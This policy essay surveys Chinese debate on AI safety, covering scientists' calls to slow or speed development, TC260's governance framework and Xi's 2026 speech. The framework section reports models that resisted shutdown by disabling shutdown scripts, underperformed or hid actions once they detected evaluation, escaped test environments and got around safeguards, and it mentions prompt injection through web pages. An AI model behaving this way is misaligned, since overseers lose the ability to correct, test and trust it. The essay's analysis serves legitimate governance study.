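Zeng argues for going slower because developers may not be able to correct the harm superintelligence causes. He thinks they can deal with privacy leaks and disinformation through repeated attack, defence and evaluation, in which testers break a model and developers repair it. But that only works if people survive the failures, and he fears that superintelligence could put society in an irreversible situation. He also expects the current method of teaching models human values through people's feedback to fail with superintelligence. If neither method works, developers need to find a better one before they build the system, which takes time.

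Zeng therefore wanted safety to come first, and said developers should not weaken safeguards out of fear that they make a model less capable. Zeng refers to safety in AI's "genes" and Zhou Bowen to safety in its "DNA", but Zhou also warns against letting safety stay ahead of capability for long.

Zeng said that a superintelligence would ideally develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself instead of following rules that people impose. His slides in *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* describe a similar move from preventing risk to "optimizing symbiosis". It is hard to see how anyone would check that a system had developed these traits, since one that had only learned to imitate empathy might pass the same tests. Zeng does not explain in the interview how to distinguish real empathy from imitation.

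Zeng said it was better to "slow down a bit", but did not say for how long, at what level of capability or under whose authority. The editor's note connects the interview to an open letter calling for a temporary "prohibition" on developing superintelligence, which some AI pioneers support. Zeng does not ask for a prohibition in the excerpts.

In 2023 Zeng had supported a more definite measure, signing the Future of Life Institute's open letter for a six-month pause. He explained to Shen Qiusha (2023) of the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* that he signed because companies were experimenting too early and too aggressively, and large models could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks. He thought six months was better than nothing but too short to think the risks through and prevent them.

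### What publication in the Party's paper shows

Above the English excerpts, China Daily printed the sentence "The views don't necessarily represent those of China Daily." This is a standard disclaimer, so it doesn't show that the newspaper was distancing itself from Zeng. The same words appear above interviews with Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, in China Daily's *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026), and with the engineer Wu Hequan, in its *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026). China Daily took all three interviews from other Chinese publications.

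Although it does not commit the leadership to anything, the *People's Daily* interview shows that in early 2026 a well-known scientist could tell the Party's readers that slower was better, and that one of the paper's commentators thought the subject worth raising. Zeng made this easier by praising China's Global AI Governance Initiative and the United Nations. He did not name any Chinese company or programme that should slow down, but he said that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development, and China is plainly one of them.

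Senior officials also talk about losing control. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang told an international business audience in Dalian that the risks of "losing control of technology" were increasingly prominent, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. He wanted governance to keep up with technology, but did not suggest that technology should wait. The Party press also prints more ordinary worries. In July Wang Meihua (2026), in *如果AI代替我们来思考*, a column for the overseas edition of *People's Daily*, asked what students lose when they let AI think for them.

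At the end of that month, *People's Daily* returned to the idea of stopping in an interview with Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on Chinese affairs, translated it. Xue called loss of control the most worrying kind of AI risk and said it had already begun to emerge. He said a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether to "hit the pause button". When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue did not answer directly, but said he wanted to avoid a cycle in which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers.

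### Warnings about self-improving AI

Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, had described the same danger a year earlier. He told the World AI Conference in July 2025 that AI was already showing some capacity for self-improvement. Once it controlled its own training, he said, it would develop faster and could go beyond what people can predict or control. He added that countries and companies that rush to deploy AI may gain a temporary advantage but are likely to weaken human oversight.

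Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), which covered the speech, noted that Zheng had briefed the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, on AI that April. His public warning makes it unlikely that the leadership hears about AI only from enthusiasts, though it does not show what he told the Politburo.

Zheng's remark about haste supports Zeng's conclusion, though Concordia does not report that Zheng asked for a slowdown. Xue seems to have moved away from a slowdown. In December 2026 he chaired a discussion in Hong Kong and said that self-improvement had already begun in the industry, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report. Even so, he preferred watching models' behaviour continuously to slowing development. This does not contradict his statement in July, because the process he wanted to avoid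 then had no engineers in it at all. But if the early stages have already begun, someone has to decide how much human involvement is enough, and Xue warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross a limit.

### Stronger defences and better machines

Huang Tiejun signed the same 2023 letter as Zeng but later preferred stronger defences to slower development. In 2015 he wrote that nothing fundamental prevented machines from surpassing the human brain, and hoped that a "super brain" would be less narrow-minded than people. In 2024 he predicted that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything people can do, and much faster, and wondered what would be left for people.

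*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces these statements and finds some careless. In 2025 Huang claimed that the pause letter had so far kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-5, although the company had released other major models in the meantime. He has also said that investment in dealing with risks should match people's enthusiasm for development, but he doubted that it would. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which he chairs, has produced little safety research.

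Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, thinks AI that learns only from data will remain fragile and hard to explain. He wants a "third generation" of AI that combines data with explicit knowledge. In 2022 he said people had expected to lose control only when machines approached human intelligence, but had "already lost control" while machines were still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks are unpredictable, and at that time he dismissed the danger that people would use AI to make weapons.

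Zhang Bo also sees a limit to what better engineering can achieve. He believes an intelligent machine needs some freedom and initiative, so nobody can make it completely obedient. In 2023 he recommended rigorous evaluations, supervision from research to use, and remedies prepared in advance. He is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security, so he has a commercial reason to stress these risks.

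Zeng's request would slow a developer down. Huang's and Zhang Bo's would take money and researchers, but the developer could keep building while those researchers worked. These two requests are therefore easier to reconcile with official policy, but only if defences improve fast enough, which Huang himself doubted.

### Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and the London statement

Other Chinese scientists have worked on international rules. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Stuart Russell of the United States. The scientists have met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

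The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 was mainly about that danger. The signatories of its statement said that some existing systems could already undermine their creators' attempts to control them, and were inclined to do so. They asked developers for assurances of safety and called for verifiable international limits on AI behaviour. The signatories included Yao, Xue, Zhu Yibo (a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun) and scientists from Shanghai AI Laboratory.

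The London meeting, held at the Royal Society on 17–19 April 2026, dealt mostly with misuse. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin attended, and Zhang's institute at Tsinghua published the statement in both languages in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The scientists predicted that on current trends, criminals and other groups with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow more slowly. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

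The scientists' main proposal on pace was for governments and developers to agree on thresholds of hacking ability. A model that reached one would have to undergo testing before deployment and, where necessary, wait before wider release. They wanted a legal agreement to require this instead of voluntary promises. They thought the delay was especially important for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall them. On biology, they wanted developers to filter dangerous knowledge out of training data, governments to set up tiers of oversight like those for hazardous laboratories, and suppliers of made-to-order DNA to screen what they make.

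This request is more precise than Zeng's, but it would not restrict the development of stronger models. A company could keep a powerful model off the market and still use it to build the next one, which is how the self-improvement that worries Xue and Zheng might start. The statement mentions loss of control only towards the end, among future risks. One likely reason is that two rival governments can agree more easily about terrorists and criminals than about whose laboratory should slow down.

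The two versions also give different figures for what is at stake. The figures are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in the English text, and hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the official Chinese translation.

Zhang Ya-Qin does not expect general AI soon, but he does not see that as a reason to put off safety work. In a December 2025 lecture summarised in *AI Safety in China #26*, he said truly autonomous and adaptable AI would take 15 to 20 years because it needs breakthroughs in dealing with the physical world and with biology. But he also said that the threat of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse had already risen from low to medium, that deception by models was becoming more prominent, and that AI agents would cause unpredictable chains of failures.

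The newsletter reports that two groups of Chinese legal scholars, one at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and one at the China University of Political Science and Law, highlighted the same extreme risks in their early 2026 proposals for a national AI law. The Academy's scholars want developers to monitor for catastrophic failures, including loss of control. The government has not said it will adopt either proposal.

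### Reasons to go faster

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, drew the opposite conclusion to Zeng's at a press conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2026. He said that American companies have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, and that they may perceive risks that Chinese developers cannot. Chinese developers may therefore have to move faster until they "could also feel the risks", according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*. Xu also called for a balance between development and managing risk. In October, the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported Huawei's own account of the session, which includes his view that the Chinese market may sense AI risk less strongly than the American one.

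Xu has a point about research, because a laboratory cannot directly study a dangerous ability that none of its models has, and American companies don't let outsiders examine everything they build. But Chinese developers can learn about many dangers from published tests and incident reports, without reproducing them first. His advice is riskier because most Chinese models are open, as he noted, and a developer may notice a serious danger only after publishing the weights. Huawei also has an interest in faster development, because it is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment this requires.

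Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, accepts part of Xu's premise, telling the Wall Street Journal that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster. Stan (2026) presented this as support for Xu in *‘Speed up their pace’*. But Qian also said that Chinese researchers do not have the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society. If they see less danger partly because they look for it less, more powerful models will not solve the problem, though more testing might.

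Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told the Journal that an existential threat seemed distant, in a report Mint republished as *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). They said Chinese models trailed American ones by months or more. A lag of only months is little comfort to anyone who takes the American warnings seriously, so the engineers' view makes more sense if they also think the Americans are exaggerating.

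A machine-learning engineer at DeepSeek surnamed Liu gave a different reason for not leaving the field to American companies. In a September 2026 WeChat post, he said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI openly and cheaply available. He compared one company's monopoly on general AI to Nazi Germany getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. DeepSeek had not adopted his position, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). The danger Liu fears would exist even if AI obeyed its makers, and it grows as the AI under one company's control becomes more powerful. He and Zeng could therefore agree about how powerful AI will be and still disagree about how fast to build it.

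Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, is the most senior advocate of speed. "Development is paramount," he told the Hong Kong forum in December 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. In 2021 Gao had warned that a machine able to improve itself could bring catastrophe. He still wanted restrictions on systems that might exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals, but he rejected slowing the whole field over any single worry.

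Gong Ke, who directs a national institute for AI development strategy, told the same forum that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and called for mandatory reporting of incidents. The comparison supports more restraint than Gong seemed to want, because regulators approve a new airliner before it carries passengers and can ground it after a crash, regardless of market demand.

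### Who can object

Zeng had already talked about AI doomsday in the country's most authoritative newspaper when Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said in September 2026 that nobody in China does. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* rejects the suspicion that such statements are a show for foreigners, because many of them come from speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences. Among academic philosophers, Yang Qingfeng (2025) compared four scientific responses to the danger in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*.

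Public opposition is much harder to find. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, argues that the public is quiet because of state control rather than because people agree. She says the state decides what AI is for, censors much of the criticism, and has dismantled the independent groups that could turn private worries into public pressure. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) lists articles that censors removed, including one warning that AI would lower the quality of creative work. After Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised a planned national internet identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account.

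Wang argues that company founders have also learned to be careful from cases like Jack Ma's, who disappeared from public view after criticising financial regulators. She thinks the problem reinforces itself, because AI helps the state find critics before they can organise.

Wang concedes that people can complain about scams and lost jobs, especially if they frame their complaints as calls for responsible governance. In a widely discussed case, a Chinese court recently ruled that a company could not dismiss a worker on the grounds that AI had taken over the job. The government also restricts products it considers harmful, such as chatbots that encourage emotional dependence. But Wang argues that the state grants such protections on its own terms and that people cannot organise to demand them.

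Xue offered another explanation for Chinese optimism in his July interview. He said Europeans and Americans remember the pain of earlier industrial revolutions, but the technologies were already mature when they reached China. This is plausible but hard to test, and it does not rule out Wang's explanation. People who seldom hear criticism of AI may sincerely like it. Therefore, neither the survey nor the absence of protest can show what Chinese people would think of AI after an open debate.

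Experts can speak more freely than the public. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 study of the China AI Safety and Development Association traces the association to the concerns of a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, so their warnings did eventually influence an institution. None of Wang's examples involves someone punished for warning about superintelligence, and most of them concern surveillance, politics or business. Her argument is therefore stronger on organised opposition and criticism of the state's own use of AI than on what scientists may say about loss of control.

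But even scientists have to consider official policy, and they have the most freedom where the leadership has not settled its view. Zeng spoke in February 2026, before American executives called for a slowdown and Chinese state media attacked the idea. By December, anyone who argued for going slower at the Hong Kong forum would have been siding with the Americans in a public dispute. So the agreement at the forum is weaker evidence of what Chinese scientists privately think than it would have been a year earlier.

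## China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024 to 2026

Zeng Yi and Xue Lan have warned about losing control of AI, but they do not write China's rules. TC260 drafts many of the technical rules under the direction of the CAC. Every September since 2024, it has also published the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists AI risks and remedies. Comparing the three versions shows which of the scientists' warnings officials have adopted, and when.

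### From a future possibility to a present fault

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024 to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The framework distinguishes inherent risks, which come from the technology itself, including its algorithms, its data and the systems it runs on, from application risks, which come from its use. It divides application risks into those affecting cyberspace, the physical world, people's thinking and ethics.

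TC260 listed loss of control last under ethics, as a future risk that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. The entry was short, but Concordia AI judged in *AI Safety in China #17* that the document as a whole dealt substantially with the risks of frontier AI.

TC260 issued version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, with help from research organisations and leading companies (Lin, 2025, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*). This version added a third group, derivative risks, for the wider effects of AI on society, the environment and ethics. TC260 moved loss of control into this group and now thought that a sudden, unexpected leap in AI's intelligence might cause it. Preventing loss of control also became one of the framework's five governing principles. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*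 identifies two other changes as the most important: a finer classification of risks and a set of principles for grading them.

A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) highlighted two further additions. First, TC260 warned that open-source foundation models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", though its only remedy was to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to others. The commentary called the remedy unsatisfying but the admission of the risk important, since most leading Chinese models are open. Second, TC260 predicted that demand for traditional labour would fall significantly, whereas the first version had referred to work only briefly and ambiguously.

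Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, at the opening of National Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three groups but now places much of what people mean by loss of control among the inherent risks of models. There, alongside "hallucinations" (confident false answers), it lists behaviour that departs from what developers expect. To finish a task, a model may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around its safeguards, deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

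A box beside this entry describes three kinds of incident:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, and altered or disabled the script that would have shut them down.
- Some recognised that they were under evaluation, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a better result.
- Some exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and entered real systems outside.

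TC260 attributed these cases to industry reports and named no model or company, so the box contains no new evidence. But it changes what a Chinese developer should look for. In 2024 the danger was that a machine might become self-aware at some unknown date, which no one could do much about that year. In 2026 the danger also includes faults that testers can search for now, and TC260 acknowledged that these faults make safety tests themselves less reliable. TC260 still lists the older and larger fear, that AI might escape human control, among the derivative risks.

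TC260 goes further in the preface, writing that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress as models learn to optimise and improve themselves. It calls for "attention and vigilance" about whether the speed and direction of that progress will exceed what people can foresee and control. Xue and Zheng Nanning had expressed the same worry more strongly. TC260 also wants researchers to work out agreed norms for catastrophic risks, which suggests it doesn't think such norms exist yet.

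### Agents, robots and export controls

Most of the new detail in version 3.0 concerns agents and robots. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained to the state broadcaster CCTV that people used to project the physical world into computer networks, but what an agent does on a network can now affect the physical world. TC260 therefore gave agents and "embodied" AI, such as robots and vehicles, their own headings. A robot may misread its surroundings because someone interferes with its sensors, or injure a person because the model controlling it hallucinates. In a warehouse or a fleet of vehicles, one machine's failure may spread to the rest.

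An appendix of about nine pages covers how to manage agents. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its work requires. A person should approve high-risk actions, and when an agent goes out of service, its operator should cancel its credentials and clear away any running processes. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, aptly compared this to managing personnel from hiring to departure. The comparison also shows a limit of the approach. These controls work well on an agent that respects its permissions, but the models in TC260's box had found ways around theirs.

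In an article published the day before version 3.0, Chen Yixin worried about hostile people using AI for cyberattacks. TC260 shares that worry in version 3.0, but also describes an agent with a legitimate task that forms the intention to attack by itself and carries out the attack, in the worst case without any warning.

The framework is also political. OhmyNews pointed out that version 3.0 includes cognitive warfare, damage to cultural diversity and threats to ideological security, and that it treats foreign export controls that cut off chips or software as an inherent risk of AI. An appendix on trustworthy AI adds respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. OhmyNews concluded that Americans fear technology escaping human control, while China is more concerned with keeping it within the order of state and society.

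That contrast is too neat, because TC260 plainly fears both and had also listed disrupted supply chains as a risk in 2024. A better criticism is that the categories don't rank the risks. A chip embargo and a model that deceives its testers are both "inherent" risks, and the classification doesn't show which deserves more money. The space TC260 gave to remedies roughly indicates where its ideas are more developed. The technical measures against derivative risks, which include AI escaping human control, take up about one page of the Chinese text, compared with three for application risks.

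### A yardstick without penalties

All three versions of the framework are non-binding guidance, and TC260 cannot fine companies for ignoring them. Wen called the framework a ruler that regulators can measure companies against when supervising them, and thought companies would also follow it to win customers' trust. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described it as a toolbox and argued that annual updates keep the CAC influential in AI policy without new legislation.

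The CAC has considerable informal influence because it both directs TC260 and decides whether a chatbot may be released to the public. A company with an application pending has good reason to follow the CAC's advice even though it isn't binding. That reason is weaker for a company that isn't seeking approval, such as a laboratory training a model for its own use.

Version 3.0 calls for developers to check safety during training as well as afterwards. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, pointed out in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that it gives no independent evaluator an enforceable right to stay in a laboratory and watch. Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write version 3.0, described three layers of assessment in which companies test themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry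 out spot checks. Li's comments appeared in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio.

In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. If officials lack routine tests for guardrails, the second and third layers cannot yet do much about the subtler behaviour in TC260's box.

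The framework also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a new product under supervision and can make mistakes and correct them. These are unrelated to the sealed test environments that are also called sandboxes. OhmyNews reported that version 3.0 includes entry conditions for each field and exemptions from liability. Regulatory sandboxes can improve safety because regulators see problems early, but their purpose is to let products reach users sooner.

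### The rules that bind

| Instrument | Date | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Binding on services for the public in mainland China |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Law, but without new duties for developers |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Government policy, with duties in general terms |
| Interim measures on human-like AI services | July 2026 | Binding on the services they cover |
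| National standard on agent safety | In drafting | Mandatory once in force |

The most important rules are the 2023 measures, which apply when a company offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. As Zhao explained, the company may have to pass a security assessment and register with the regulator before launch, and afterwards it must police content, protect users and label what its AI produces. Regulators can also examine how the company trained the model, including its data, data labels and algorithms. The measures expressly exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

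Under TC260's 2024 testing rules, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a company's question bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. In two further samples, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should. This is a serious test of content that penalises a model for refusing everything, but it provides little evidence about loss of control. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test would pass, and TC260 has since warned about such models.

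Open-weight models are another gap. According to Zhao, a developer that only publishes a model's parameters may not be providing a service to the public. A company that builds a chatbot on the model must register, but someone who runs it privately has no reason to. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, noted that China lacks adequate ways to assess open models and track their spread. They proposed a permanent centre to sort models into three tiers by ability and reach. They did not think open models urgently needed regulation yet, but warned that a jump in capability could change that quickly.

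An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added the law's first article on AI, which supports research and infrastructure and calls for better ethical norms, risk monitoring and supervision. Concordia AI judged in *AI Safety in China #23* that the article is mainly a policy signal. Although it is part of a national law, while the 2023 measures are departmental rules, it places no new binding obligations on developers and does not deal with specific dangers, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks.

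Rules for agents are developing faster. When OpenClaw spread across China in early 2026, the industry ministry warned of its security flaws on 5 February. In March the national cyber emergency team described how hidden instructions on web pages could make it leak data, and Chen's ministry issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". In May the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued guidelines that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk of agents. According to The Standard, developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour. Users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say.

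"Loss of control" has a narrower meaning in the guidelines than in Zeng's interview. It covers both agents that resist being switched off and the much more common ones that delete the wrong files. The remedies overlap, because an operator who can reliably interrupt an agent that makes mistakes has at least part of what is needed to stop one that resists. But a duty to "improve" an ability is hard to enforce until someone specifies how good it has to be.

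The mandatory standard could supply that. Under Chinese law, companies must meet mandatory national standards but can choose whether to adopt recommended ones. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told reporters that a mandatory standard for agent safety would be the first of its kind in the world. While the standard is being prepared, TC260 is also working on voluntary practice guides. It published one on deploying and using agents securely in July 2026, and on 18 September it asked for comments on another about developing them.

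The measures on human-like services, which concern products such as AI companions, took effect in mid-July, according to a weekly digest from a national research centre for industrial control security. The state has usually issued binding rules when, as in this case, it could already observe a harm and identify a provider.

### Zhou Bowen's working group

Much of the detail will come from the AI working group that TC260 set up on 20 March 2026 under Zhou Bowen. Until then, a group on emerging technologies handled AI along with subjects such as quantum computing. Zhou's four vice-chairs come from the national cyber emergency team, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the state centre that evaluates information technology security. Zhou is therefore working mainly with specialists in network security and policing, who may be more used to *anquan* in Chen's sense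 than in Zhou's.

At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results. A few days later TC260 published its priorities for 2026:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications;
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is;
- human-like interactive services;
- agents;
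- safety guardrails;
- data security and personal information.

Concordia AI read the list as the group's most immediate drafting work. Deception, self-improvement and help with biological weapons are not on it by name, although a standard on agents or guardrails could cover some of them. The list gives little support to Zhou's argument for building safety in from the start, since guardrails are the late addition he criticises. It predates version 3.0 by about five months, so TC260 may choose differently for 2027.

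The group also has to propose a system of AI safety standards. TC260 published the first plan for one in January 2025, to turn version 1.0 of the framework into standards. When Zhou's group began work, nobody had revised the plan for version 2.0, and version 3.0 came out less than six months later. TC260 can rewrite a list of risks every year, but a standard needs drafting, consultation and approval, and companies then need time to comply, so the standards in force will tend to reflect an older view of the risks.

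### Whether China will have an AI law

China has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in its plan for 2025. Concordia AI described the approach since then as adding provisions on AI to existing laws. In September 2026, The Straits Times reported that a Chinese official had said research on broader AI legislation was being accelerated.

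Scholars have meanwhile written their own drafts. The team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which wants developers to monitor for catastrophic failures, has set out ten main changes for a fourth version of its "AI Model Law", including one that would extend developers' duties to agents. The group centred on the China University of Political Science and Law published a draft in 2024. In 2026 it called for technical standards for frontier safety, emergency procedures and rules on who is responsible for an extreme risk. Some of the Academy's authors now also advise the second group, and Concordia AI thought the two efforts might be converging.

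If a national law included these duties, it could apply to a developer before any product existed, which the 2023 measures cannot easily do. The drafts make it more likely that a law would mention extreme risks, but they have no official status. The duties as reported also would not necessarily slow development. A company could monitor, assess and prepare for emergencies while training a stronger model every few months, unless the law also specified what result would require it to stop.

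### AI Plus and the order of priorities

In August 2025, while the scholars were drafting, the State Council issued its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, a plan to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan set adoption targets for intelligent devices, agents and similar applications of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Local officials will find it easier to measure adoption than to measure how many accidents they have prevented.

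CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on putting AI safety governance into practice, described the aim of AI Plus as a "flywheel" in which innovation and use drive each other. CAICT wrote that industry could develop sustainably only with a "safety core" inside the flywheel. On this view, safety sustains development and is not a reason to slow it. TC260 took a similar position in version 3.0, which makes promoting innovation the "first priority" and preventing risks the starting point and the goal.

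In a long report on AI safety, summarized in *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT acknowledged that artificial general intelligence might escape human control but gave the problem a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. A sensible argument for this ranking is that regulators have limited staff, fraud and data leaks are harming people now, and a rule against a danger nobody understands may be a bad one.

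But a risk also depends on how severe the harm would be. CAICT's reasoning would be sound if the harm were moderate, or if safeguards could be ready soon after the danger became likely, but Zeng and others deny both for loss of control. CAICT also made its judgement before the incidents that TC260 listed in September 2026. People regained control in those incidents, so they do not show that a catastrophe is near, but they make it harder to call the smaller failures that might precede one "unlikely in the near term". CAICT gave loss of control a low priority but did not neglect it, having added it and deception to its safety benchmark by February 2026.

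In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan said that before Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in April 2026, severe risks had risen much higher on the Chinese government's agenda, but the leadership had not made up its mind about them. This fits the documents better than the view that Beijing dismisses loss of control or the view that it has embraced the warnings. TC260 can add a paragraph about self-improving AI before officials have decided how to respond to it.

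### Products have waited, training has not

China has shown that it will hold back an AI product. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, but for more than five months only people with an invitation or a business account could use it. The CAC published its restrictive draft rules in April and the softer final version in July. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August, two weeks after the rules took effect, and several other Chinese companies released chatbots at about the same time. American users had been able to try ChatGPT since November 2022.

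The regulator was probably not the only cause of the delay, since Baidu also had a product to improve and a limited supply of chips. But the companies launched their chatbots together as soon as they were approved, which is hard to explain by engineering alone. No government in Europe or America had kept a whole group of companies' chatbots from the public. China's regulator did so mainly out of concern about what the chatbots might say rather than what they might do.

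The rules delayed the public release of Baidu's chatbot but did not delay work on its next model. In June 2023, two months before the public could use the chatbot, Baidu announced Ernie 3.5, a stronger model to run it. The wait may even have given engineers more time to work on the new model, though a company that cannot sell its product also has less money for training.

Registration later became more routine. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year. Registration still takes effort, and a company that fails has to correct its model and try again. But the CAC registered more than four services a week in 2024, so the requirement is a condition of entering the market and does little to limit the technology.

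None of China's binding rules caps the computing power a developer may use or requires a pause when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Regulators' objections to training data can force a company to clean its data or retrain, but this affects how the company builds a model more than how capable the model may become. The strongest government limits on Chinese training have been American chip restrictions, which Beijing opposes. Lee (2026) observed in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither side agreed to slow anything down when Xi and Trump met in September 2026.

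Chinese officials could defend regulating AI at the point of release by arguing that most harm reaches people through products, that providers are easy to find, and that research confined to a laboratory seems to threaten nobody. The last argument is weaker now than it was in 2023. TC260's examples include models that broke out of test environments and entered real systems, so a model can do harm outside the laboratory while it is still being tested. A developer can also use an unreleased model to build its successor, a process TC260 warned about in its preface. To regulate that model, officials would need a rule that applies during training and sets the level of danger at which work must stop.

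## Xi Jinping's 2026 speech in Shanghai: open models under human control

On 17 July 2026, two months before TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework, Xi Jinping gave his first keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that countries should share AI openly and keep it under human control. These aims conflict when a developer publishes a powerful model that anyone can download and change. By the autumn, Chinese ministries were drafting rules on which AI technology could leave the country.

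### Four points in Shanghai

In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, Xi (2026) first urged countries to "seize this rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source and sharing. To address the risks, he said, governments should set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. They should also prevent misuse and ensure that AI is "always under human control". He added that AI must not erode the world's cultures and that countries should agree on a global system of governance, with an important role for the United Nations.

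Xi had already promised human control in his 2023 initiative, and Premier Li Qiang called it a red line at Davos in January 2024, according to Concordia AI. In Shanghai, Xi also called for better measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS said in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that she knew of no earlier case of him raising that danger about AI specifically. In January he had raised it at a Politburo study session about future technologies in general.

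Arcesati warned that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published in the Party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech interpreted control broadly, to include preserving people's own judgement and power. Arcesati did not think it was clear that the leadership worries about misaligned models in the way AI safety researchers do.

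One possible sign that it does is Xi's reference to 内生和衍生 risks, officially translated as "inherent and secondary". Arcesati thought it might show concern about flaws in the models themselves. However, TC260 uses the same Chinese terms for two of its three groups of risks, inherent and derivative, and by September its inherent risks included foreign chip embargoes. Xi may have been using the standard vocabulary, so the phrase is weak evidence of what worries him.

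The translation of *anquan* matters here too. In the official English text, Xi asks how to ensure "security" when algorithms take part in decisions. The newsletter Sinocism's translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), uses "safety". "Safety" fits better here because Xi was asking about the algorithm's part in the decision and did not mention an enemy.

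Observers at the conference disagreed about how much the speech would change. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo calls Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking and quotes a leading safety researcher's joke that the remarks "could have been written by me". Alvin Graylin writes in the same report that people close to the regulators still understood "safety" as security and control of information, and that leading Chinese developers mostly treated it as a matter of compliance. Both accounts can be true, since a leader's speech affects what officials are allowed to discuss sooner than it affects what they inspect.

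### Unequal access as a danger

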